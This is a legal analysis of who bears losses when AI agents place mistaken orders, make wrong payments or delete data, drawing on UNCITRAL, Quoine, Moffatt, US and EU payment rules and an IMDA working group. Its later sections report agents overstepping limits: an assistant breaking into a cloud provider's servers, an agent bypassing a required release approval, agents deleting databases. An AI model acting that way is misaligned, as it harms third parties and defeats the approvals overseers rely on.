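UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as AI models do.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the lamps, these factors point to the shop, even if the application provider runs the agent on its own servers. The shop can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

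Article 8, which countries may leave out, offers a way to escape the consequences. The wholesaler may not rely on the order if two things are true:

1. The shop could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it.
2. The wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it.

Under the guide, the first condition depends on whether the party could have expected the particular action when it happened, not on whether agents make mistakes in general. Otherwise the wholesaler could always argue that the shop should have expected a mistake, since everybody knows that agents make them, and the rule might never apply. The shop would have a reasonable case if its agent had never misread a quantity, but not if the shop had seen the agent add a zero twice in the past month.

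UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional partly because some delegates thought a special rule was unnecessary and feared it would interfere with national contract law. The article also creates different rules for the same mistake. If a clerk writes 100 instead of 10 on a paper form, only the ordinary law of mistake applies, but if an agent makes the same error, Article 8 applies too.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

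A well-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerned a false statement rather than an unwanted order. The case was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims dispute decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

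Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

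If other courts follow this reasoning, the shop can't argue that its agent ordered the lamps and the shop didn't. The case decides little else about agents that act. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a similar claim. Careful testing wouldn't help the shop in the same way, because a buyer owes the contract price whether or not it was careless.

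The chatbot also did not change a booking or issue a refund. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether a promise by software can create a contract, or whether a customer could hold the airline to an absurd offer, such as a C$1 flight. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the ruling, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

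### Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) comes much closer to the lamps, because programs on both sides made the contracts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader. B2C2 traded there with its own software. The trouble developed as follows:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. The supply of orders on the platform thinned out.
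2. B2C2's software was short of market data, so it used a fallback price that its programmer had set. It offered to sell the currency ether for 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04.
3. The thin market made it look as if two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. The platform automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

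On 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2 won on the contract claim. The majority held that the two customers had made no mistake about the terms of the trades, since both programs had worked as designed. They had mistakenly assumed that the platform would not fail. Even if that mistake had been enough, B2C2 would also have had to know of it. To decide whether it did, the majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting by mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he set the price to exploit that. The majority answered no, because he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something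 unexpected happened.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's own programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades, since the error was obvious and nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or an outsider. He counted Quoine's carelessness against it, but not enough to justify such a windfall for B2C2.

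### When nobody programmed the choice

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. IMDA says it is an open question whether the test extends to AI agents. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for AI that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

The shop is in one respect better placed than Quoine's customers were, because its agent disobeyed an instruction and the mistake concerns the quantity, which is a term of the contract. The wholesaler might reply that the shop had agreed to accept whatever its agent ordered. The majority in Quoine said that the traders were content to abide by what their algorithms did, at least within the programmed limits. A limit of 50 units in the agent's settings would therefore help the shop show that it had never accepted an order for 100.

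The shop must still prove that the wholesaler knew of the mistake, and the majority's test works poorly here. The model developer trained the sales agent's model, the application provider built the product, and the wholesaler wrote the instructions. Probably none of them thought about a tenfold error in an order for lamps. If a court looked only at what they had in mind when they built the agent, it would almost never find knowledge, and sellers could enforce nearly every mistaken order.

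The test is less harsh if courts pay attention to its second half, which also counts what the person running the software learns before the contract. Suppose the wholesaler's manager notices that customers' agents often add a zero to orders by mistake, but leaves automatic acceptance on because those orders are profitable. A court could find from the manager's knowledge that the wholesaler was exploiting mistakes.

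The sales agent's own records might also matter. If it wrote "this order looks ten times too large" before accepting, that note would be weak evidence of why the model acted, like the PocketOS agent's "confession". But it would show that the warning signs were in the data, which would help establish what a reasonable wholesaler would have noticed.

Mance's test suits AI agents better because it doesn't depend on finding a human mind behind each choice. But its results are hard to predict because they depend on what a court considers commercially reasonable. Any trader would notice a price 250 times too high. An order for 100 lamps at the normal price is harder to judge, because plenty of shops want 100 lamps. Mance's remedy also assumes that cancelling the sale is still fair to everyone. If the wholesaler has already shipped the lamps or turned away another buyer, a court might refuse, so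 the shop should report the error as soon as it finds it.

### Would apparent authority help?

Apparent authority binds a principal to a deal its agent had no permission to make, if the principal led the other side to believe the agent had permission. If a shop's employee has bought from a wholesaler for years, the shop can't get out of a larger order by citing a private instruction to buy no more than 10 lamps.

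Extending this rule to AI agents has some appeal, because the shop gave its agent an account and a means of payment, and the wholesaler couldn't see the shop's instructions. The rule also sensibly prevents a seller from enforcing a deal if it knows the agent has exceeded its authority.

However, attribution already treats the order as the shop's without any inquiry into authority. Under agency law, a human agent who exceeds their authority may also have to compensate whoever loses by it, but a program can't pay compensation. In *Quoine*, Mance briefly questioned whether the platform had apparent authority to sell bitcoin that one of the customers didn't own, but the parties had not explored the point on appeal.

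The most useful part of the doctrine is its requirement that the other party relied on the agent's order. If the shop's agent attached a statement to every order saying that the agent may spend no more than $500, a $3,000 order would contradict its own attachment. The wholesaler could hardly claim to have relied on that order, whether a court called the problem lack of authority or mistake.

### May a seller enforce an obvious error?

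The wholesaler's best argument is that the shop chose this risk. The shop knew that agents make mistakes and could have set a limit or had a worker check the order. Making the shop pay gives it a reason to take such precautions next time. The argument is good when the mistaken order looks ordinary, because the wholesaler could not have caught the mistake.

The argument is a bad one when the error is obvious, because the wholesaler could then have prevented the loss by asking one question. If their other conditions are met, both the US law of mistake and Article 8 prevent a party from profiting from a mistake it should have noticed. Singapore's common law rule requires actual knowledge of the error, but a court may infer that knowledge if the party was probably aware of the error, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing.

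A seller may know that agents sometimes err without knowing that a particular order is wrong, but its records can help it estimate how likely an error is in that order. Suppose buying agents turn 1% of orders for 10 lamps into orders for 100 and make no other errors.

| Type of customer | Orders meant to be for 10 | Orders meant to be for 100 | Orders for 100 received | Share of those that are mistakes |
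| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small shops | 999 | 1 | About 11 | 91% |
| Hotel chains | 800 | 200 | 208 | 4% |

The same order is very probably a mistake if it comes from a small shop and very probably genuine if it comes from a hotel chain. These figures are invented, and courts don't use a formula to decide what a seller knew. But the figures suggest that the more a seller knows about agents' errors in general, the weaker its case becomes, because it is harder to explain why it didn't query an unusual order.

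A seller might try to avoid knowing about mistakes by automating its sales and not checking them. Low and Mik, two commentators quoted in *Quoine*, warned that if only actual knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who used automated contracting would be immune from the doctrine of mistake. A test based on what the seller should have known removes that advantage.

### Settling it in the contract

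The shop and the wholesaler can avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms beforehand. IMDA describes a company that has staff review its agents' purchases weekly and negotiates a right to reverse any purchase within that week. The wholesaler might charge more for this right, or refuse it for goods made to order. A buyer with enough bargaining power could insist on it and leave small suppliers with the cost of the returns.

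A right to cancel trades has to be in the contract itself. Quoine had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but under its user agreement completed orders were irreversible. The Singapore Court of Appeal found no term that allowed Quoine to cancel.

Standard terms for agents are still at an early stage. The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model rules, adopted a set of them for digital assistants in consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), which covers deals between businesses, is a working draft dated 28 May that the institute has not yet adopted.

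If the shop has to pay for 100 lamps, it may still have a claim against the company that built its agent. The UNCITRAL Model Law does not affect such claims, and whether they succeed will depend largely on what the shop's contract with that company allows.

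## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment?

Even when contract law holds a buyer to a mistaken purchase, payment law may let the buyer get the money back through a bank or card company. This depends mainly on whether the buyer authorised the payment. The bank or card company usually has to refund most or all of an unauthorised payment, but a complaint about an authorised one is mostly a matter between the buyer and the seller.

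This division works well for theft. A bank can improve its security checks, but it can't tell whether a customer wanted the camera they paid for. The test was also fairly easy to apply, because whoever used a card was nearly always its owner, somebody the owner had lent it to, or a thief. An agent is most like the borrower. The user deliberately gave it access and allowed it to buy things, but may never have authorised the payment it made.

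Suppose a consumer asks a shopping agent for a camera with a lens, and the agent pays a seller $400. Any of these things could have gone wrong:

- The consumer had set a limit of $300.
- The limit was $500, but the agent chose a camera without a lens.
- The agent paid the $400 twice.
- The seller was a fraudster who had no camera to sell.

### Bank transfers and credit cards in the United States

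Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). When a thief uses a stolen card, the consumer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most $500 if they tell it later. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, there is no cap on losses from transfers made after those 60 days. A bank can't collect even the $50 unless it has told the customer about these rules, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions*.

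The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or password to, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives family members as an example. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, even when an agent does something the consumer never intended. On that reading, the caps don't apply and the consumer bears the whole loss.

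The consumer probably can't avoid the exclusion by arguing that it refers to "a person" and software isn't one. If the agent is a tool, the consumer made the payment, and if the relevant person is the company behind the agent, the consumer gave that company access. The consumer has a better argument if the agent never received their card number or password and paid with a separate, limited credential from the card network, because it is then less clear that the consumer handed over anything that gives access to the account.

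The agent's provider might also have duties under Regulation E. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says "financial institutions" include any company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider that gives users its own payment credential could therefore have to investigate errors and refund the money itself.

Consumers have 60 days from the statement to report an error. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days (90 for debit card purchases) if it credits the disputed money in the meantime. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm writing for banks, points out that "errors" include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones.

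Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, however late the cardholder reports it. But the cap does not apply if the person who made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this exception arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions.

Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the card company within 60 days of the statement, and the company must settle the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until it does, they can withhold the disputed amount. This right doesn't depend on who authorised the payment, so it is often more useful against an agent's mistakes than the $50 cap.

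Businesses get less protection on bank transfers. Suppose a shop's buying agent sends a supplier $4,000 instead of $400. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the order generally binds the shop, even if unauthorised, as long as the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the shop had agreed to. The shop would then have to recover the money from the supplier.

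### Consent in the EU and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's current payment services directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody used a lost or stolen card or password, and all of it if the payer was grossly negligent.

A bank can't delay the refund because it suspects the customer was negligent. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), a customer in Poland had typed her login details into a fake bank website and lost about €700. The court held that the bank had to refund her first and could reclaim the money only by proving that she had been grossly negligent.

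Agent users seem better off under PSD2 than under Regulation E, because PSD2 has no general exclusion for payments made by someone the payer gave access to. The bank also has to prove that the payer authorised the payment, and a correct password isn't necessarily enough. But the payer gives consent in whatever form they agreed with the bank, so the bank could argue that they consented to any payment made with valid credentials, whatever they had told the agent. It could also argue that giving an agent the login was gross negligence. The law firm Ashurst treats liability for an agent's unauthorised payments as an open question.

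PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must prove their identity in two of three ways: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the resulting code must be tied to the amount and the payee. A user who is asleep when the agent tries to buy something can't complete these steps.

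Payments that a seller starts under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription, don't need fresh authentication. Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, conclude that agents' purchases don't belong in this category, because the seller doesn't start them. A bank that lets an agent's payment through without the required authentication takes a considerable risk, because if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the payer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

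A new payment services regulation will replace many of these rules. The Council adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote as of 2 November (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The new rules will apply between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so none will apply before about the middle of 2028.

The April 2026 text from the Council of the EU (2026) doesn't mention AI agents in its rules on authorisation, but several provisions would affect them:

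- A payment is unauthorised if a third party starts or changes it without the user's consent.
- Banks must let customers set spending limits and must refuse payments that exceed them. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, unless the customer has changed or switched off the delay.
- A bank that has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence can take up to 15 business days before it refunds or refuses, which reverses the court's October ruling.

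A provider whose agent starts transfers directly from users' bank accounts may need a licence as a payment initiation service. Under the new text, such a service may not alter the amount or the payee. The user's bank would refund an unauthorised payment first, and the service, if responsible, would have to repay the bank.

Britain has kept its own version of PSD2, with a cap of £35 instead of €50. When a consumer in Britain is tricked into sending a bank transfer, the sending bank normally refunds them up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half the refund. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might adapt this split for fraud involving agents, but notes that there is no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's limit.

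### The $400 camera

The table shows who would most likely bear the loss if the seller doesn't offer a refund.

| What went wrong | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent exceeded a $300 limit | Consumer | Probably the consumer | Unsettled; probably the bank if the consumer had set the limit there |
| The camera has no lens | Consumer | Probably the consumer, but the seller may lose a dispute | Seller, if the consumer returns the camera within 14 days |
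| The seller charged one order twice | Seller or bank | Seller | Seller or bank |
| The agent placed two orders | Consumer | Probably the consumer | Unsettled, but the consumer can return the second camera |
| The seller was a fraudster | Consumer for a transfer; a debit card may allow a chargeback | The seller's bank, if the seller has vanished | Usually the consumer for a transfer; a card may allow a chargeback |

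A chargeback reverses a card payment under the card network's private rules. The cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which then collects it from the seller if it can. These rules cover both debit and credit cards, so they can help where Regulation E doesn't.

Suppose a consumer tells an agent to spend no more than $300 on a camera, and it spends $400. Who bears the loss depends on where the consumer recorded the limit. If the limit appeared only in the conversation with the agent, neither the bank nor the seller could have known about it. If the card company received it with the payment request, the agent probably lacked apparent authority to spend $400. In the US, a transfer that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorised, which weakens the claim of a consumer who keeps the camera.

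European consumers might also be able to get a refund under a rule in both PSD2 and the new text. It applies even to authorised payments, if the payer didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The rule covers payments initiated by or through the seller, including card payments, and the payer has eight weeks to claim. A consumer who set a limit of $300 could hardly have expected to pay $400. The bank could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the agent approved the exact price at checkout, but that argument works only if the agent's approval counts as the consumer's, which is in dispute.

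In the missing-lens case, the agent paid a permitted amount to a genuine seller, so the payment was probably authorised. The seller also delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so it is hard to call the goods "not delivered as agreed". Goodwin still expects unhappy consumers to frame their complaints that way, and says that in practice the seller bears the loss when they succeed.

EU and British consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days for any reason, so they rarely need payment law to recover money an agent spent wrongly. That right doesn't cover flights. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connection with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is nearly useless, even though it meets every instruction the passenger gave. The passenger could claim that a usable connection was an implied condition, but no payment rule clearly supports that claim.

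If a double payment occurs because the seller charged one order twice, the second charge is an ordinary error that existing procedures cover. If it occurs because the agent lost the reply to its first order and placed another, the bank has correctly carried out two valid instructions. An American consumer could call the second payment an "incorrect" transfer, but that term fits a bank's mistake better than an agent's. A European consumer could argue that they consented to only one purchase. The bank would then have to prove that they consented to both, and two successful logins might not be enough.

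When an agent buys from a fraudulent seller, users who paid by credit card are in the best position, because they can dispute the charge on the ground that the goods never arrived. With a bank transfer, the outcome depends on who started the payment. If the agent sent the money, the transfer was authorised. If the fraudster tricked the agent into revealing a password and then took the money, the transfer looks more like theft. In its 2021 guidance, the CFPB treated transfers as unauthorised when a fraudster had obtained a consumer's login by deception. The guidance didn't cover agents, but it would be odd to treat a deceived agent differently from a deceived consumer.

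Under the new EU text, customers get a full refund for transfers they authorised if the fraudster posed as their own bank. This refund doesn't cover payments to a fake camera shop. Customers also get their money back if the bank had objective reasons to suspect fraud and failed to suspend the payment, but an unusual payment isn't enough reason by itself. Britain's refund scheme for deceived consumers would cover a fake shop, but it isn't clear that it applies when the shop deceived only the agent.

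### How payment schemes record consent

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle with reliable evidence of what the user had allowed. Technology companies and card networks have built systems to provide it. Clifford Chance (2026) counted four major standards that had appeared within a year, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.

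AP2 records the user's permission in mandates, which are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. In the first version, from September 2025, an "intent mandate" described what the agent could buy while the user was away, and a "cart mandate" recorded the user's approval of an exact basket. Version 0.2 has one mandate for the checkout and another for the payment, according to the documentation cited in *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on limiting wrong payments.

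OpenAI and Stripe's protocol gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens that stand in for the card number. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a seller's website so the seller can distinguish it from a malicious bot.

A token capped at $300 would have stopped the $400 payment, and a token that works only once would have stopped the second charge. Neither would have detected the missing lens. A mandate could include the words "with a lens", but then some program has to compare them with the seller's product description. Identifying the agent also doesn't show that the seller is honest.

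Signed evidence can hurt the consumer too. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it. If the mandate says "a camera, up to $500" and the agent buys one without a lens, the mandate helps the bank prove that the consumer authorised the purchase. In a similar example from the trade publication Electronic Payments International, an agent told to find a flight for less than €500 could obey and still make a poor choice.

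### What the rules say about disputes

Google presented AP2 as a way to establish accountability for fraudulent or incorrect purchases. A signed mandate can show what the user permitted, but who bears the loss still depends on payment law, the card network's rules and the contracts between the companies. Under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the seller remains responsible for returns and refunds, as in any other online sale.

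Goodwin reports that Visa's rules require an agent platform to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records of each transaction. Chargeflow, a company that sells chargeback software, says that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 contain such duties but no separate dispute rules for agents. A cardholder must therefore dispute a payment on an existing ground, such as fraud, non-delivery or duplicate processing. None of these grounds clearly covers a payment made by an agent that misunderstood its user.

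A platform that follows the rules will probably avoid fines from the network, according to Goodwin, but a user can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it. Few people would sue over $400, and the platform controls the records that would be the main evidence.

### Proposals and objections

Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. The IMF (2026) discusses agents that pay under mandates and treats liability as unresolved. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) reports that the British government consulted in July 2026 on consent, authentication and liability for agents' payments. In the EU, the proposed Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026 has an article on consumer contracts concluded by AI agents. Chargeflow says it would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers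 control their agents, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Those measures might prevent some wrong purchases, but they don't establish who refunds them.

Banks worry that they will have to pay for mistakes they couldn't have prevented. Dickinson Bradshaw warns that banks may "unwittingly" underwrite the risk that agents get transactions wrong. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, concluded after a symposium with technology companies, merchants, policymakers and consumer advocates that existing consumer protection rules have "an uncertain application" to agents' payments. It also credits those rules with giving people the confidence to adopt electronic payments. Consumers may be reluctant to use agents if they must bear the loss from every mistake.

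The banks' objection is convincing for the missing lens, because a bank never sees what the user asked for. It is much weaker for a spending limit that the bank has received in machine-readable form, because the bank can easily refuse a $400 payment when the limit is $300. The new EU text applies this reasoning to limits that customers set with their bank. But it also forbids banks from verifying the consent that a customer gave to a payment initiation service, so a limit agreed only with an agent's provider might never reach the bank.

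Merchants object that they pay for other people's mistakes. If a seller makes $40 on each $400 camera and loses a dispute without getting the camera back, it needs nine more sales to cover the $360 the camera cost. Goodwin adds that sellers with too many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their ability to take cards. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent platform by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. A small merchant can show its return terms before the agent pays, though this helps only if the agent passes those terms on to its user.

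## Who is liable when an agent destroys data or harms an outsider?

A bank can sometimes refund a wrong purchase, but it can't restore a deleted file. Somebody who loses data to an agent has to seek compensation from a company or person behind it, and their chances depend heavily on who they are. Take three claimants:

- The shop's own agent deletes its customer database. The shop spends $60,000 rebuilding the records and loses $440,000 in sales.
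- A consumer asks a personal assistant agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent deletes 12,000 family photographs.
- A piano teacher takes bookings through a website. A parent she has never met tells an agent to get a lesson on Tuesdays, and the agent cancels a whole term's bookings to make room. Pupils stay away, and she loses $3,000 in fees.

| Legal route | The shop | The consumer | The piano teacher |
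| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | A claim against its suppliers, often with a low cap | A claim against the application provider, with help from consumer law | No contract with the parent or the agent's provider |
| Negligence | Possible, but the contract may limit it | Possible, but costly to prove | Her main route, if the law lets her recover purely financial loss |
| EU product liability | No, because it is a company | Yes, for private photographs | No, because she uses the records for work |

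### What can the shop claim under its contracts?

The shop has to find a promise that the application provider broke. Contracts for business software often promise little more than that the service will be available and roughly match its description, so an agent can delete the wrong database without the provider breaking either promise.

The contract may also make the customer responsible for the agent's actions. IMDA's working group applied the law to a hypothetical assistant whose terms do this and warn that it may act unexpectedly. A provider with such terms can argue that the customer knew of the risk and accepted it.

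Even if the shop finds a broken promise, other common terms can reduce its claim. Suppose the shop pays $200 a month for the agent. A clause that excludes lost profits removes the $440,000 in sales from the claim. A cap equal to 12 months' fees then cuts the remaining $60,000 to $2,400, less than half a percent of what the shop lost.

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses from a particular kind of claim. Software suppliers often give customers one against claims that their product infringes a copyright or patent, but that doesn't cover deleted data. Customers often give suppliers one too. If the shop has promised to cover claims arising from its use of the agent, and its own customers sue the provider over their lost records, the shop may have to pay the provider's losses as well.

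A large buyer can negotiate a higher cap on liability for lost data, but a small application provider takes a serious risk by agreeing to one. Its own contract with the model developer probably has a cap too. If the provider accepts liability of $500,000 and can recover only $10,000 from the developer, it must pay the other $490,000.

### Which laws limit these terms?

Singapore's IMDA names the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act 2003. The first is a British statute that Singapore also applies. Under it, a business can use a contract term to limit its liability for negligent damage to property or finances only as far as the term is reasonable. The same test applies to terms limiting liability for breach of contract if the customer had to accept the supplier's standard terms.

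A court deciding whether a cap is reasonable considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. The shop could argue that a large provider can insure against deletions far more easily than a shop can. The provider would reply that without the cap it would have to charge more than $200 a month. The Act generally doesn't help if foreign law governs the contract, as it often does with American suppliers.

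In California, a company can't use a contract to avoid liability for its own fraud or for harm it causes wilfully. The state's Supreme Court held in 2025, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that this rule also invalidates caps on damages for wilful harm. But companies rarely intend for an agent to delete a customer's database, so a cap in a contract between two businesses will usually be enforceable.

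Consumers have more protection. Under EU law, an unfair term in a trader's standard contract doesn't bind a consumer. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 also has a rule that seems to fit the case of the photographs. If digital content that a trader supplied damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation.

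Members of IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain relies on disclaimers, the user will bear all the risk. They didn't settle how far disclaimers should go. They thought that in the meantime developers shouldn't overstate how reliable their agents are and then rely on sweeping disclaimers.

### Who owes a duty of care?

Negligence law matters most to the piano teacher, who never agreed to anyone's terms. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. In Singapore, this requires foreseeable harm and a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, called proximity. A court can still decline to find a duty for policy reasons.

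IMDA's group discussed a similar case. A user, Alice, tells her assistant to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The assistant needs details from a document she keeps with a cloud provider, whose service is down. It breaks into the provider's servers to get the details, prolonging the outage and exposing other customers' data.

The group generally agreed that carelessness by the companies behind the assistant, or by Alice, could foreseeably harm strangers. Proximity was harder to establish, because a duty to everyone the assistant might affect would be a duty to the whole world, and courts have long resisted duties that wide. One possible answer is that companies sell agents for large-scale use and keep fixing their flaws after the sale. Some members also argued that the more control a company has over an agent, the closer its legal proximity to the agent's victims.

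The parent is a more natural defendant on this point, because the parent sent the agent to this teacher's booking page. But the parent is also the least likely to have been careless.

The shop had a contract with the application provider, so a court may refuse to impose a duty that gives the shop more than that contract does. The shop might instead sue the model developer, with which it may have no contract, but the developer could cite the chain of contracts linking it to the shop in its defense.

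### How much care is enough?

One mistake doesn't prove carelessness, so the claimant has to identify something that a reasonable defendant would have done differently. IMDA's group looked for such steps among the things each party controls. For example, a deployer might have to choose more suitable tasks for its agent, and a model developer might have to disclose known weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation.

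The members disagreed about how much model developers should do. Some thought they should deal only with general risks, because nobody can anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Others thought developers have the most control over the model and should therefore do more, including giving other companies the information they need.

The group suggested judging users of a product sold to the public by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Alice had told her assistant to ask before any sensitive or high-impact step. It seems unreasonable to expect more of her, such as staying up until midnight to watch it. The same reasoning would probably protect the parent, unless the agent had cancelled other people's bookings before.

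In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. This is close to the calculation a deployer would use to decide whether a check is worth its cost, except that Hand's *L* includes other people's losses.

Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing a $500,000 database to a mistaken command. The expected loss across all customers is $500,000 a year. If a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion costs the company $20,000 a year, omitting the delay looks careless. Courts treat the formula as a guide, and they rarely have such precise figures.

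Error limits and test results could provide some of the missing evidence. If a provider sets a limit of 0.25% for wrong deletions, measures 2% and releases the agent anyway, the claimant has a strong case. Companies might avoid testing so that no such evidence exists, but a court could well decide that releasing an untested agent that can delete data is careless too.

### Must anyone have foreseen what the agent did?

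A defendant is liable in negligence only for a foreseeable type of harm, but the way the harm happens need not be foreseeable. In the leading case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (House of Lords, 1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

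An agent's unexpected behaviour may not matter legally if the kind of harm it caused was foreseeable. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen the theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could cause financial losses.

The result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. The harm Alice's assistant caused is easy to foresee if described as "financial loss", but hard to foresee if described as "a break-in at a cloud provider", since the program's job was to book classes. The three claimants here can show foreseeability more easily, because an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones, and a scheduling agent may cancel the wrong bookings.

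Some members of the group went further and argued that anyone who builds or uses an agent has foreseen and accepted the risk of unpredictable behavior, because everybody knows that agents behave unpredictably. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval to release it from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval and released the fix.

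The argument is too broad because it would make every outcome foreseeable in negligence, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability. UNCITRAL's guide rejects similar reasoning about mistaken orders. A better version would rely on known patterns. For example, after the deletions of 2025 and 2026, a company that gives an agent full access to a live database can hardly claim that a deletion was unforeseeable.

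### Proving who caused the loss

The claimant must also show that the loss would not have happened if the defendant had taken care. IMDA's group disagreed about how hard this is. Some members thought courts could manage with familiar tools, such as dividing the loss by each party's share of the blame. Others thought AI created far harder evidence problems. A claimant may need secret code and training data, and even an expert with access to both may be unable to explain why the model made a particular choice.

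It is hard to prove that a developer trained its model badly, but much easier to prove that a safeguard was missing. If an agent deletes a shop's data and the hosting company's logs contain a deletion request but no request for confirmation, the shop can argue that a confirmation step would have stopped the deletion, whatever happened inside the model. This probably steers claims towards hosting companies, application providers and deployers, even when a better model would also have prevented the loss.

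The agent's written reasoning can help, but it is weak evidence of why the model acted, as was the PocketOS agent's "confession". Alice's assistant wrote that it would normally have consulted her about such a serious step, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up. This suggests clearer instructions from Alice would have made no difference.

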